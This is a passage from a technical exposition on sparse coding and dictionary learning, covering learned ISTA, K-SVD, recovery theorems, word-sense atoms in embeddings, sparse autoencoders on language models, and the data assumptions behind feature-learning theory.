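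The off-diagonal entries of I − ηMᵀM are −η⟨Mᵢ, Mⱼ⟩, so each active unit suppresses the units whose atoms overlap positively with its own. As the third unit grows, it removes the evidence for the other two, an effect known as explaining away. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, describe how a single feedforward layer fails to do this, using two edge detectors of similar orientation. If an edge matches the first almost exactly, the layer still activates both, because, given the input, neither unit's output depends on the other's.

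A higher threshold can sometimes make up for the missing suppression. A bias of −1.7 in the example gives (0, 0, 0.3), which identifies the right atom but greatly understates its strength. To see when such a threshold exists, suppose that k atoms are active with strengths between a and b. The inner product with an active atom is at least a − (k − 1)μb, since each of the other active atoms can subtract at most μb. The inner product with an absent atom is at most kμb. A single threshold is sure to separate the two groups if the first number exceeds the second, or equivalently if

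k < (1 + (a/b)/μ)/2.

This condition is the same as the one for uniqueness when all the strengths are equal, but stricter when they vary, which is why Papyan and colleagues describe the guarantees for thresholding as weaker than those for basis pursuit and matching pursuit. With μ = 0.8 and one active atom, the weakest strength must be more than 80% of the strongest. If strengths range from 1 to 2, no threshold works, because M₃ at strength 2 produces an inner product of 1.6 in the second unit, while M₂ at strength 1 produces only 1.

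A ReLU layer can recover the active atoms even when its weights only approximate them. In *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) let each neuron's weight vector lie within a small distance δ of its atom. Each active atom then adds at most δ + μ times its strength to the input of a neuron whose atom is absent. They set the threshold at 2k(δ + μ) times the average strength, which is twice the average size of this worst-case interference. If δ and μ are small enough for the weakest active atom to clear that threshold, the layer identifies the active atoms with high probability. One layer therefore recovers which atoms are present when the atoms barely overlap or the threshold suits the range of strengths. Otherwise, its units need some way to suppress one another.

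### Training the iterations

Gregor and LeCun wanted to compute sparse codes fast enough for real-time image recognition. They wrote out a fixed number of ISTA steps as the layers of a network, and replaced the matrices Mᵀ and I − ηMᵀM and the thresholds with weights learned by gradient descent. They trained the network to predict the optimal sparse code for each image patch, which a slower algorithm had computed in advance. They called this method learned ISTA, or LISTA.

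The tests used patches of 10 × 10 pixels, with dictionaries of 100 and 400 atoms. The table gives the squared error between each method's code and the optimal one. FISTA is a faster version of ISTA that adds momentum to the updates.

| Method | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One trained layer, no suppression | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 iteration | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 7 iterations | 0.52 | 1.62 |
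| FISTA, 1 iteration | 21 | 22 |

A single round of learned suppression roughly halved the error of the plain layer. FISTA needed 18 iterations to reach the same error with 100 atoms, and 35 with 400. LISTA can beat a general algorithm because it only has to work on inputs like those in its training set. Gregor and LeCun give no guarantee that running it for more steps than it was trained for would bring its output closer to the optimal code.

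Later work reduced what the network has to learn. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) cites a version that performs well when it learns only the step sizes and thresholds. In Fujita's own experiments, which used several layers of sparse codes, adding a few ordinary iterative steps to a LISTA-style network improved its results, and the combination was still much faster than iteration alone.

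Some theorists take unrolling as a general account of deep networks. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) interpret convolutional networks and transformers as unrolled algorithms for compressing data. LISTA is weak evidence for this view because its designers built the structure of ISTA into the network and supplied the sparse codes as training targets, while an ordinary classifier is given neither that structure nor those targets.

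### Learning the dictionary as well

So far we have assumed that M is known. In dictionary learning, the algorithm is given only the inputs. It can recover the atoms at best up to their order, sign and length, because the inputs stay the same if we reorder the atoms and their coefficients together, or multiply an atom by a nonzero number and divide its coefficient by the same number.

The usual approach, which Olshausen and Field also used, alternates between updating the codes and updating the dictionary. K-SVD, one of the best-known methods, was published by Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein in 2006. It first finds a sparse code for every training example with a method such as orthogonal matching pursuit, then updates the atoms one at a time. For atom j, it takes the examples that use this atom, subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, and finds the single pattern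 that best fits the remainder. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix factorisation, gives both the new atom and its coefficients in those examples.

Methods of this kind work so well that, according to *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, practitioners consider the problem solved. But the joint problem is not convex, so an algorithm can settle on a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) saw K-SVD do this in simulations with fairly sparse codes, even when they took the best of five random starts.

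Spielman and colleagues also gave what they believe was the first efficient algorithm proven to recover the dictionary. They assume that M is square and invertible, that there is no noise, and that the nonzero entries of the codes fall at random. If the columns of X are the training inputs and the columns of Z are their codes, then X = MZ. Because M is invertible, the rows of X and Z span the same space. Each row of Z holds one atom's coefficients across the dataset and is mostly zeros. A mixture of two such rows has more nonzero entries than either, because the two atoms rarely appear in the same inputs. The rows of Z are therefore the sparsest vectors in the row space of X, and the algorithm finds them by minimising the l1 norm in a series of linear programs.

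The proof covers codes with up to about √n nonzero entries and needs somewhat more than n² examples. A better proof could not raise this sparsity limit much, because Spielman and colleagues show that programs of this form fail once the number of nonzero entries exceeds roughly √(n log n). The argument also fails for overcomplete dictionaries, because Z then has more rows than X, and the rows of Z cannot all lie in the row space of X.

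*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, by Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge, Tengyu Ma and Ankur Moitra, deals with the overcomplete case, for d up to a constant multiple of n. It assumes that the atoms have low coherence, that the active atoms are close to a random selection, that their strengths average zero, and that every nonzero strength is at least some constant C in absolute value. The number of active atoms can be as large as a small constant times 1/(μ log n), only a logarithmic factor below the uniqueness bound. The simplest version of the algorithm repeats two steps:

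1. Compute the inner product of each input with each estimated atom, keep those of absolute value at least C/2, and set the rest to zero.
2. Move each estimated atom Mⱼ by a small multiple of the average of (x − Mz) sign(zⱼ).

The first step is a single layer of thresholding, which suffices because the coherence is low and the strengths have a known minimum. If this step identifies the active atoms and their signs correctly, the second step moves each estimate, on average, almost directly towards the true atom. The distance to the true atom then shrinks by a constant factor with each iteration until it is of order √(k/n). A more elaborate update removes nearly all of the remaining error.

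All of this depends on a warm start, in which every estimated atom begins within a distance of order 1/log n of a different true atom. Otherwise, the first step may pick the wrong atoms. Random vectors are too far away to serve as a warm start. For n = d = 10,000, a random unit vector has an inner product of only about 0.04 with its closest atom, so the distance between them is about 1.4, while 1/log n is about 0.1. Arora and his co-authors get the warm start from a separate procedure that picks pairs of inputs and gives extra weight to other inputs that resemble both. When the paired inputs share exactly one atom, the dominant direction of the reweighted data lies close to that atom.

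### Why this does not explain network training

These theorems show that an algorithm can find the dictionary efficiently from data of the form x = Mz + ξ, which was not obvious. They don't show whether gradient descent on a network would find it. Ordinary training doesn't solve linear programs or use a separate procedure to locate the atoms. It starts from random weights, which are too far from the dictionary for the Arora proof to apply, and it has to learn its thresholds instead of being given C. A classification loss also doesn't directly reward learning an atom that is irrelevant to the labels.

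Rangamani and colleagues came closer to a real network by studying an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, with one ReLU layer and the same weights for encoding and decoding. For non-negative codes and atoms with low coherence, they proved that the average gradient of the reconstruction error nearly vanishes in a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary. Their simulations suggest that the error also has a local minimum there, although the codes in those simulations had only one or two active atoms. Training would therefore be unlikely to move a network out of this neighbourhood once it got there. The proof fixes the biases in advance and doesn't show how a network with random weights would reach the neighbourhood.

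## Word meanings as sparse combinations

Dictionary learning works on any collection of vectors, and in the 2010s researchers began to apply it to the meanings of words. A word embedding represents each word in a vocabulary by a vector, typically of a few hundred numbers. A program computes these vectors from a large body of text so that words with similar neighbours receive similar vectors. The vector for "trousers", for example, is close to the vector for "blouse".

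Each word gets only one vector, however many meanings it has. "Tie" can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, and all of these uses contribute to the same 300 numbers. The general feeling among researchers was that this mixes the meanings up for good. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the meanings can be recovered, because the vector is approximately a weighted sum,

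v_tie ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the vectors that the three senses would have if they were three different words. (Sanjeev Arora and Tengyu Ma, two of the five authors, also worked on the overcomplete dictionary-learning algorithm described above.)

### Merging two words into one

Word embeddings don't have a separate vector for each sense of "tie", so Arora and colleagues created artificial ambiguous words. They picked two unrelated words at random, replaced every occurrence of either with a single new word, and computed a vector for it while keeping all other word vectors fixed. The new vector lay almost in the plane spanned by the two original vectors. The cosine of its angle with the plane averaged 0.97, whereas for a random vector in 300 dimensions it would average about 0.07.

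The explanation starts from a model of how text arises, which the same five researchers had introduced in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015). At each point in a text there is a current topic, or "discourse", represented by a vector c that drifts slowly as the text goes on. Each word w appears with probability proportional to exp(⟨c, v_w⟩), which favours words whose vectors point in the direction of c. This model links the vectors to simple counts. If p(w) is the frequency of a word and p(w, w′) is the probability that two words appear close together, their pointwise mutual information is

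PMI(w, w′) = log[p(w, w′) / (p(w) p(w′))].

The pointwise mutual information of two words is positive when they appear together more often than chance would predict. Under the model, it is approximately proportional to the inner product of their vectors, ⟨v_w, v_w′⟩.

Now merge a word w₁ with a word w₂ that is ten times rarer. A neighbour of w₂ that never appears near w₁ will appear near the merged word exactly as often as it did near w₂. But the merged word is 11 times as frequent as w₂, so chance would predict 11 times as many of these encounters, and the PMI falls by log 11, or about 2.4. For neighbours of w₁ it falls by only log 1.1, or about 0.1. The merged word's vector has to fit these lowered values. If few words are neighbours of both, and the neighbours' vectors are otherwise spread evenly, Arora and colleagues show that the best fit is roughly

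(1 − γ₁ log(1 + 1/r)) v₁ + (1 − γ₂ log(1 + r)) v₂,

where r is the ratio of the two frequencies and γ₁ and γ₂ are small constants. The rarer word loses more weight, but the loss grows only with the logarithm of r.

The merged words behaved in much the same way. The weight on the more frequent word stayed near 1, while the weight on the rarer one was about 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r, where r is the ratio of their frequencies, with considerable scatter. A word ten times rarer than its partner therefore had a weight of about 0.5, whereas weights proportional to frequency would have given it a tenth of its partner's weight. At a ratio of 100, the formula gives the rarer word a weight of zero.

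### How much of a rare sense survives

The final version of the paper, published in 2018, modifies the model of text and proves a different rule, in which the weights are proportional to frequency, as one would expect if a word's vector were a plain average over the contexts in which the word appears. The two rules predict different weights for rare senses, but merged words are not ideal for choosing between the rules, since the senses of a real word are often related.

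In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) tested how well word vectors capture real word senses. They used Wikipedia links to label nouns with classes from a set of 34, so "apple" is sometimes labelled a food and sometimes an organisation. They then computed an ordinary vector for each word and a separate vector for each of its labelled senses. They trained classifiers to list all of a word's classes from one of three vectors: the ordinary vector, an equally weighted sum of the sense vectors, or a sum weighted by frequency. With 400-dimensional vectors and a small neural network as the classifier, the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were 0.84 for the equal sum, 0.79 for the ordinary vector and 0.76 for the frequency-weighted sum.

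Ordinary vectors thus seem to give rare senses more weight than their frequency would suggest, but less than equal weight. That agrees better with the logarithmic rule than with the proportional one, although Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used a different embedding method. The classifier was still much worse at finding a sense in the ordinary vector when the sense made up less than 30% of a word's uses. The equal sum scored well with a single vector of the same length, which suggests that the problem is the weighting rather than the vector's capacity.

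### Discourse atoms

Even if v_tie is a weighted sum of sense vectors, any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. To identify the senses, Arora and colleagues assumed that different words share them. The clothing sense of "tie" should point in roughly the same direction as "trousers" and "blouse", because the same topic produces all three. A limited set of topic directions should then be enough to build the vectors for the whole vocabulary.

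The sparse coding model applies here with a word's vector as the input x. Arora and colleagues applied K-SVD to the vectors of about 60,000 words, computed from 3 billion words of Wikipedia, with n = 300 dimensions, d ≈ 2,000 atoms and at most k = 5 atoms per word. They called the columns of the dictionary discourse atoms. One can interpret an atom by listing the words closest to it. One atom is near "instagram", "twitter" and "facebook", and another is near "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytosol". Almost all the nonzero coefficients were positive, although the method did not require this.

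The table shows the five atoms for each of two words, with three of the nearest words to each atom.

| Atoms of "tie" | Atoms of "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

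The method finds the garment and drawn-match senses of "tie" and the metal-coil and water-source senses of "spring", but it also makes mistakes, most often in the last atom or two, such as the opera singers under "tie". An atom is a topic in which a word tends to appear, so atoms do not correspond one to one with dictionary senses. Two senses that occur in the same topics will share atoms, and one sense that occurs in several topics will be split. Two of the atoms for "tie" are about sport and three of those for "spring" are about the season, while neither the act of fastening nor the act of jumping has its own atom.

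Arora and colleagues chose the number of atoms and the limit of five per word by experiment. They settled on 2,000 atoms after running K-SVD several times from different random starts. Many atoms from one run had a close match in another, and merging the two dictionaries gave one of about the same size. This is fairly good evidence that the atoms reflect structure in the data, since atoms that depended on the random start would be unlikely to recur across runs. The limit of five is harder to defend as a fact about language. It applies to every word, including those with one meaning, and the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried, which based the number of atoms on a word's frequency, were no better.

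Others had already used sparse coding to make word vectors easier to interpret. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) turned 300-dimensional vectors into 3,000-dimensional ones in which 91% of the entries were zero. That left about 270 active entries per word, compared with five in the discourse atom model. They then showed people the four words that ranked highest on one coordinate, along with an intruder that ranked low on it. Across several kinds of vector, people found the intruder 57% of the time with the original coordinates and 71% with the sparse ones. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, cite a larger gain, from 46% to 92%, for a non-negative method that Brian Murphy and colleagues published in 2012.

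### Picking the senses out of a line-up

Arora and colleagues used what they called a police line-up to test how well the atoms capture senses. College students used eight related words to describe each of the 704 senses that WordNet, an electronic dictionary, lists for 200 ambiguous words. For "axe" as a tool, the related words included "handle", "wood" and "chop". The algorithm received one of the 200 words and a line-up of 20 senses, some belonging to that word and the rest drawn at random from other words. It had to pick out the word's own senses, using the atoms of the word and of its inflected forms.

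When the algorithm picked four senses per word, 63% of its choices were correct and it found 70% of the true senses. The 2018 version of the paper reports 65% and 75%. Random guessing would score about 18% and 20%. The algorithm did about as well as graduate students who took the same test and were not native speakers but had used English for seven to ten years. Three older programs that group a word's neighbours into clusters scored little better than chance, but their designers had built them to organise web search results.

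The line-up test is easy in one respect, because its false senses come from random other words. Most of them belong to unrelated topics, so a method that captures only a word's topics can reject them. The atoms would probably have done worse on a line-up that required fine distinctions between related senses.

The result changed little with two other embedding methods, GloVe and word2vec. Both scores fell by less than one percentage point with GloVe and by two to five points with word2vec. They fell by 23 points with the vectors of Murphy and colleagues, even though people had found the coordinates of those vectors easy to interpret.

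### Vectors that change with the context

Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, start with one vector for each word, and each layer then adjusts it according to the surrounding text. By the later layers, "left" in "he left the house" and "left" in "his left hand" have different vectors. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun (2021) asked whether these vectors are also sparse combinations. They trained one non-negative dictionary on the vectors from all 12 layers of BERT, a language model from 2018. A single dictionary made sense because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so an atom that enters at one layer can persist through later ones.

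At the input, one atom responded to "left" in every sense. By layer 2, most of its strongest responses were to "left" meaning "departed", and by layer 4 all of them were. Yun and colleagues then used the strength of this atom at layer 4 alone to predict whether "left" was a verb in sentences that linguists had annotated. The F1 score was 96.5%, slightly above the 96.3% of a BERT model trained specifically to label parts of speech. However, the result covers only one word, and telling a verb from an adjective is easier than telling apart two senses of a noun.

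Many other atoms were unrelated to the meaning of any single word. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest responses at layers 4 and 6 fitted this pattern, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. In a model of this kind, the atoms describe whatever the network has computed about the text so far, and word senses are only an early part of that.

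Klindt and colleagues trace the sparse autoencoder back to sparse word vectors, by way of work by Arora and Yun. A sparse autoencoder is a one-hidden-layer network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) return to the question of whether a sparse code separates a word's meanings, and use it to test these autoencoders. They collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences for half of the pairs, as "space" does in a gap between teeth and an open space in a jungle, and different meanings for the other half. For each sentence, they recorded which unit of the autoencoder responded most strongly to the word. The autoencoder is right if the top unit is the same for a shared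 meaning and different for different meanings, so chance is 50%.

Minegishi and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 4 of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. These got a modest 60% to 67% right, depending on their size. Three autoencoders released by other groups scored as follows.

| Language model | Accuracy | Same top unit, same meaning | Same top unit, different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
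| GPT-2 small | 66% | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 51% | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 74% | 70% |

Even in the best case, the top unit usually stayed the same when the word's meaning changed, so it seems to have identified the word more reliably than the sense. Newer types of autoencoder, designed to improve the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active units, had lower overall F1 scores than the plain ReLU version. A code can therefore be sparse and accurate without its units corresponding to meanings.

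The test may understate how well the autoencoders distinguish a word's meanings. Minegishi and colleagues point out that the strongest unit sometimes represents something other than the word's meaning, and a weaker unit might then represent the meaning. One of their ReLU autoencoders had 531 units active at a time, so many weaker units could have done this. The strongest unit was also more likely to differ between meanings from about layer 6 onwards, so low scores at layer 4 may be partly because GPT-2 had not yet computed which meaning was intended.

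### What this lends to theories of feature learning

Yuanzhi Li, who co-wrote the polysemy paper, later used x = Mz + ξ in neural network theory, in the work with Allen-Zhu and with Wen introduced earlier. The results on words make that choice more reasonable. They show that the equation describes vectors computed from text fairly well, with an overcomplete dictionary and very few active atoms, and that people can recognise many of the atoms.

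Dictionaries learned from real data differ from those in the theorems, whose proofs usually assume that atoms barely overlap and that inputs select them more or less at random. When Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding a second time, to the atoms themselves, the atom for biochemistry was roughly a combination of a broader direction for biology and one for chemistry. Atoms for neighbouring subjects therefore overlap, and some regularly occur together, as the two sports atoms do in "tie".

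Like the dictionary-learning theorems, these results are not evidence about how training finds features. In each of the word studies, the researchers first obtained the vectors and then ran a separate algorithm to find the atoms, usually after choosing the size of the dictionary, so no neuron had to learn an atom as its weight vector. Arora and colleagues could also recover senses, with some loss, from older vectors computed from PMI by linear algebra, without training a neural network, so the sparse structure in those vectors must come from the statistics of the text.

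## The data assumptions used in theories of feature learning

The equation x = Mz + ξ alone rules out almost nothing, because any vector x satisfies it for some M, z and ξ. To prove a theorem, theorists must also specify how the atoms are arranged, how often each one appears, how large the noise is and how the label depends on the code.

### The standard assumptions

Allen-Zhu and Li use the following version, and the other papers discussed here change parts of it.

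- M is square (n = d) and its columns are orthonormal, so each atom has length 1 and any two are at right angles.
- The entries of z are independent and symmetric, so zⱼ is as likely to be positive as negative. Each entry is either zero or between 1/√k and 1 in absolute value. About k of the d entries are nonzero, and k is at most d^0.499, just under √d.
- ξ is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ/√d in each coordinate and a total length of about σ. The signal Mz has a length of about 1, and σ can be any constant, so the noise may be longer than the signal.
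- The label is y = sign(⟨w*, z⟩), where the entries of w* are all of similar size.

Orthonormal atoms give ⟨Mⱼ, x⟩ = zⱼ + ⟨Mⱼ, ξ⟩, so the inner product with an atom is that atom's coefficient plus a little noise. Allen-Zhu and Li show that training leaves a dense mixture, a small component spread over very many atoms, in each neuron's weights. Another reason they chose orthonormal atoms is that overlap between atoms then can't cause this mixture, so it must come from gradient descent. They add that their results extend to atoms with low coherence.

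Independence means the presence of one atom carries no information about the others, so a proof can analyse each atom separately. Symmetry makes the contributions of the other atoms average out to zero. The minimum strength of 1/√k leaves a gap between present and absent atoms where a threshold can be set. The average of zⱼ² is also about the same for every atom, which keeps common atoms from crowding out rare ones. In the early training that Wen and Li analyse, a neuron's weight along an atom grows exponentially at a rate proportional to this average, so the weight along an atom that appeared twice as often would grow at twice the rate.

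The label is deliberately simple. It is the sign of a linear function of the code, so the difficulty lies in recovering the code from a noisy input. *Local Signal Adaptivity* (Karp, Winston and colleagues, 2021) argues for this emphasis. Most explanations of why networks outperform kernel methods rely on complicated target functions, which may not resemble real data. The paper instead attributes the networks' advantage on images to finding a sparse signal in noise.

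### What a threshold gains

The opening section showed that when a single atom is active, noise can overwhelm a linear classifier without overwhelming a threshold neuron. The same holds when many weaker atoms are active. For example, suppose n = d = 10,000, k = 64, each active entry is ±1/√64 = ±0.125, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate, and every entry of w* is ±1. The signal and the noise then both have a length of about 1.

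A linear classifier that knows the dictionary computes

⟨Mw*, x⟩ = ⟨w*, z⟩ + ⟨Mw*, ξ⟩.

The first term adds 64 numbers of size 0.125 with random signs, so its typical size is 0.125 × √64 = 1. The second adds noise of typical size 0.01 from each of the 10,000 atoms, so its typical size is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Because the signal and noise are equally large, the classifier gets the label right only about 75% of the time.

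Applying a threshold to the inner products before adding them raises accuracy to about 97%. The inner product is about ±0.125 for an active atom and about 0 for an absent one, each with an error of about 0.01. A cutoff of 0.0625 is more than six standard deviations from both, so keeping only the inner products that exceed it in absolute value identifies the active atoms correctly in all but a few inputs per million. The sum then includes noise from only 64 atoms, with a typical size of 0.01 × √64 = 0.08, while the signal is still about 1.

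A ReLU neuron does not quite do this, because it also shrinks each active entry, here from 0.125 to 0.0625. That halves the signal to 0.5 but leaves the noise at 0.08. If the entries vary in strength, the shrinkage also distorts their proportions, because an entry of 1 keeps 94% of its strength while an entry of 0.125 keeps half. A layer of ReLU neurons therefore only approximates the labelling rule, though it still removes most of the noise.

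The theorems hold for sufficiently large d, so their conditions can look odd at ordinary sizes. Allen-Zhu and Li allow a second kind of noise that adds small random multiples of the atoms, up to k^−0.501 each. For k = 64 this limit is 0.1245, just below the weakest genuine entry of 0.125, and a threshold of 0.0625 would not remove noise of that size.

### A sparse hidden layer

The calculation also predicts how often hidden neurons should be active. Suppose that training aligns a neuron with one atom and sets its threshold at 0.0625. Allen-Zhu and Li's paired neuron would then be active whenever its atom is present, which is in 0.64% of inputs. A single ReLU neuron responds to only one sign, so it would be active on 0.32% of inputs, compared with about half at a random start with no bias. If every neuron in the layer is aligned in this way, only a tiny fraction of them will be active on any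 one input.

The model predicts that activity should fall far below one half as neurons align with atoms and their thresholds rise. It does not predict the exact percentage for real networks, because nobody knows k or d for real data. The percentage also depends on how many atoms each neuron responds to, and a neuron that responds to three would be active about three times as often as a neuron that responds to one. Low activity alone would not show that neurons had aligned with atoms, because in this example a paired neuron with random weights of length 1 and the same threshold would be active on only about 0.001% of inputs.

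### Variants of the model

Wen and Li keep the atoms orthonormal but let the input dimension n be an arbitrary power of d, much larger than d itself. The entries of z are −1, 0 or 1, and the average number of active atoms is of order log log d, which is about 2.2 for d = 10,000. They chose this instead of a constant because more than a third of inputs would contain no atoms if the average were one. For the same d, if we set the unspecified constants to 1 and take n = d², the noise has length about 170 and the signal about 1.5. Yet the noise changes the inner product with any one atom by only about 0.017, while the atom's presence changes it by 1.

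They also point out that many inputs share each atom, while the noise vectors of two different inputs are almost at right angles. A representation built from atoms can therefore group inputs, but one built from noise leaves every input isolated. This matters in their setting because the network trains without labels.

Ahn and colleagues use only one active atom, so x = λyMⱼ + ξ, where λ is the signal strength, the label y is the sign of the active entry, and ξ is Gaussian noise. Rotating the noise doesn't change its distribution, so they can treat the atoms as the coordinate axes. This simplification lets them focus on how a network learns its threshold.

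Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, change the label instead. Each pattern is either present or absent, and the label depends on how many patterns from a hidden class-relevant group are present. For example, y might be +1 when more than half of the group is present, or when the number present is odd. The second rule is not a linear function of the code. Patterns within the group may depend on each other as long as each is equally correlated with the label, but the patterns outside it, called background patterns, must be independent. A background pattern may appear in up to half of all inputs, so the code need not be sparse, and the prediction that the hidden layer will be sparse does not necessarily hold.

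In another family of models, an image consists of patches. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) use two patches, one containing yμ, the label y times a fixed signal vector μ, and the other containing only Gaussian noise. The network applies the same weights to both. It can fit the training set either by learning μ or by memorising the noise in each example, but only learning μ helps on new images.

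| Work | Atoms | Code | Dense noise | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | n = d, orthonormal | About k active, with k up to d^0.499 | Can be longer than the signal | sign(⟨w*, z⟩) |
| Wen and Li | n much larger than d, orthonormal | About log log d active, each ±1 | Much longer than the signal | None in training, ⟨w*, z⟩ or its sign in later tests |
| Ahn and colleagues | n = d, orthonormal | One active, ±λ | Gaussian | Sign of the active entry |
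| Shi and colleagues | Orthonormal | Each pattern 0 or 1, not always sparse | None | Set by the number of relevant patterns present |
| Cao and colleagues | A single atom μ | ±1, in one of two patches | Fills the other patch | Sign of the atom |

The two-patch model is still in use, for instance in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025). *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that noise in real datasets varies by class, and modifies the model to match.

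Allen-Zhu and Li developed a richer patch model in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020). Each class has two atoms, as a car might have wheels and headlights, and most images of the class contain both. An atom occupies only a few patches, but every patch may also contain faint traces of all the atoms. In their main example with 100 classes, an image has 10,000 patches, and each may contain up to 0.001 of any given atom. An atom's traces can therefore add up to 10 over the whole image, while an atom that is properly present contributes about 1. A linear classifier fails for the same reason as before, except that the unwanted contributions accumulate over patches instead of atoms. The network suppresses the traces with a smoothed ReLU that is almost flat near zero, instead of a negative bias.

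### The contrast with Gaussian inputs

The main alternative in the theory of feature learning assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that all the structure is in the label. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) defines a multi-index model as one where the expected label is g(Lx), where L is a matrix with r rows and r is usually much smaller than the input dimension n. The label therefore depends on only r directions of the input, and feature learning means finding them. *The Generative Leap* (2025) describes this as arguably the simplest instance of linear feature learning.

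The rotational symmetry of Gaussian inputs makes these models easy to analyze. With one relevant direction and a network of one matching neuron, the expected loss depends only on the inner product between the neuron's direction and the true one, so a problem in thousands of dimensions reduces to tracking a single number. Theorists can then calculate how many examples learning requires. According to *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025), neural networks need close to the minimum number of examples, whereas an earlier analysis required on the order of n². Allen-Zhu and Li guarantee success with a number of examples polynomial in d, but do not specify the power.

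The two approaches overlap. If there is no noise and the atoms are orthonormal, then z = Mᵀx, and Allen-Zhu and Li's label becomes sign(⟨Mw*, x⟩), which is a multi-index model with r = 1. If the inputs were isotropic Gaussian, the only direction to learn would be Mw*, a mixture of every atom, and no one could identify the individual atoms from the inputs or the labels.

In the calculation with 10,000 atoms, each entry of z is usually zero and occasionally ±0.125, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.01. To see what sparsity adds, we can replace each entry with a Gaussian variable that has the same standard deviation. The covariance of the inputs does not change, but the signal now has the same distribution as the noise. The linear classifier is then optimal, so no network could exceed its 75% accuracy. The rise to 97% therefore comes entirely from the sparsity of the code.

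### Reasons for choosing the model

Allen-Zhu and Li justify the model by its long use for images, text and speech. Wen and Li cite the work on the visual cortex and on ambiguous words, and conclude only that their setting and practical data "share some similar structures". These are reasonable grounds for assuming a sparse code, but they do not support the stronger assumptions of independence and orthogonality. The usual justification for those assumptions is mathematical. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* defends nearly independent codes on the grounds that researchers originally designed sparse coding to find them, but this does not show that real data have such codes. In the work on colour described earlier, for example, the coefficients for red and green were never active together, so they were not independent.

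Allen-Zhu and Li's work on ensembles gives a more specific reason to avoid Gaussian inputs. Averaging the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts usually improves accuracy on real images. With Gaussian inputs or mixtures of Gaussians, they found that averaging did not help, and this held for several network architectures and several ways of generating labels. The benefit must therefore depend on some structure in real inputs. The result does not show that this structure is a sparse code, and their explanation depends on each class having several atoms, any of which is enough to identify it.

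### Overlapping atoms

Orthonormal atoms cannot be overcomplete, since at most n directions in n dimensions can be mutually orthogonal. Low coherence is a natural relaxation of orthogonality, and *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) notes that randomly chosen dictionaries have low coherence with high probability, even when the number of atoms d is as large as n^100.

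The thresholding argument works only if the atoms overlap little enough, and the limit depends on k. In the example above, suppose two atoms typically have an inner product of ±0.01, as random directions in 10,000 dimensions do. The 64 active atoms then add interference of about 0.125 × √64 × 0.01 = 0.01 to the inner product with an absent atom, which is no worse than the dense noise. But if the 10,000 atoms are random directions in only 400 dimensions, the typical inner product is ±0.05 and the interference is also about 0.05. More than a fifth of the absent atoms would then exceed the threshold of 0.0625, and the layer would no longer be sparse.

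Real atoms are also not random directions. When overlapping atoms tend to appear together, as with the word atoms described earlier, their interference does not cancel as it would if their signs were independent.

### Patterns that occur together

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, state that the features in real networks are rarely independent, because concepts that occur together in data tend to be active together. Here a feature, or atom, is a concept with its own direction in a network's activations. They tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. The atoms are correlated, and their frequencies differ by a factor of several hundred. None of the five types of autoencoder they trained recovered the atoms perfectly, although every input was a sparse combination of them.

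Some theorems allow a limited form of dependence. One result in *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) holds for any distribution over sets of active atoms, provided that all atoms are equally likely to appear and all pairs are equally likely to appear together. This still excludes the ordinary case where "December" appears with "Christmas" more often than with "volcano". In the extreme case, where two atoms always appear together with equal strength, no algorithm could separate them, because the data would contain only their sum.

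Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, make a deeper objection, which is that overlap between related atoms can be useful. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia, then trained an autoencoder to compress these lists and rebuild them. To rebuild the entry for word i, the autoencoder computes

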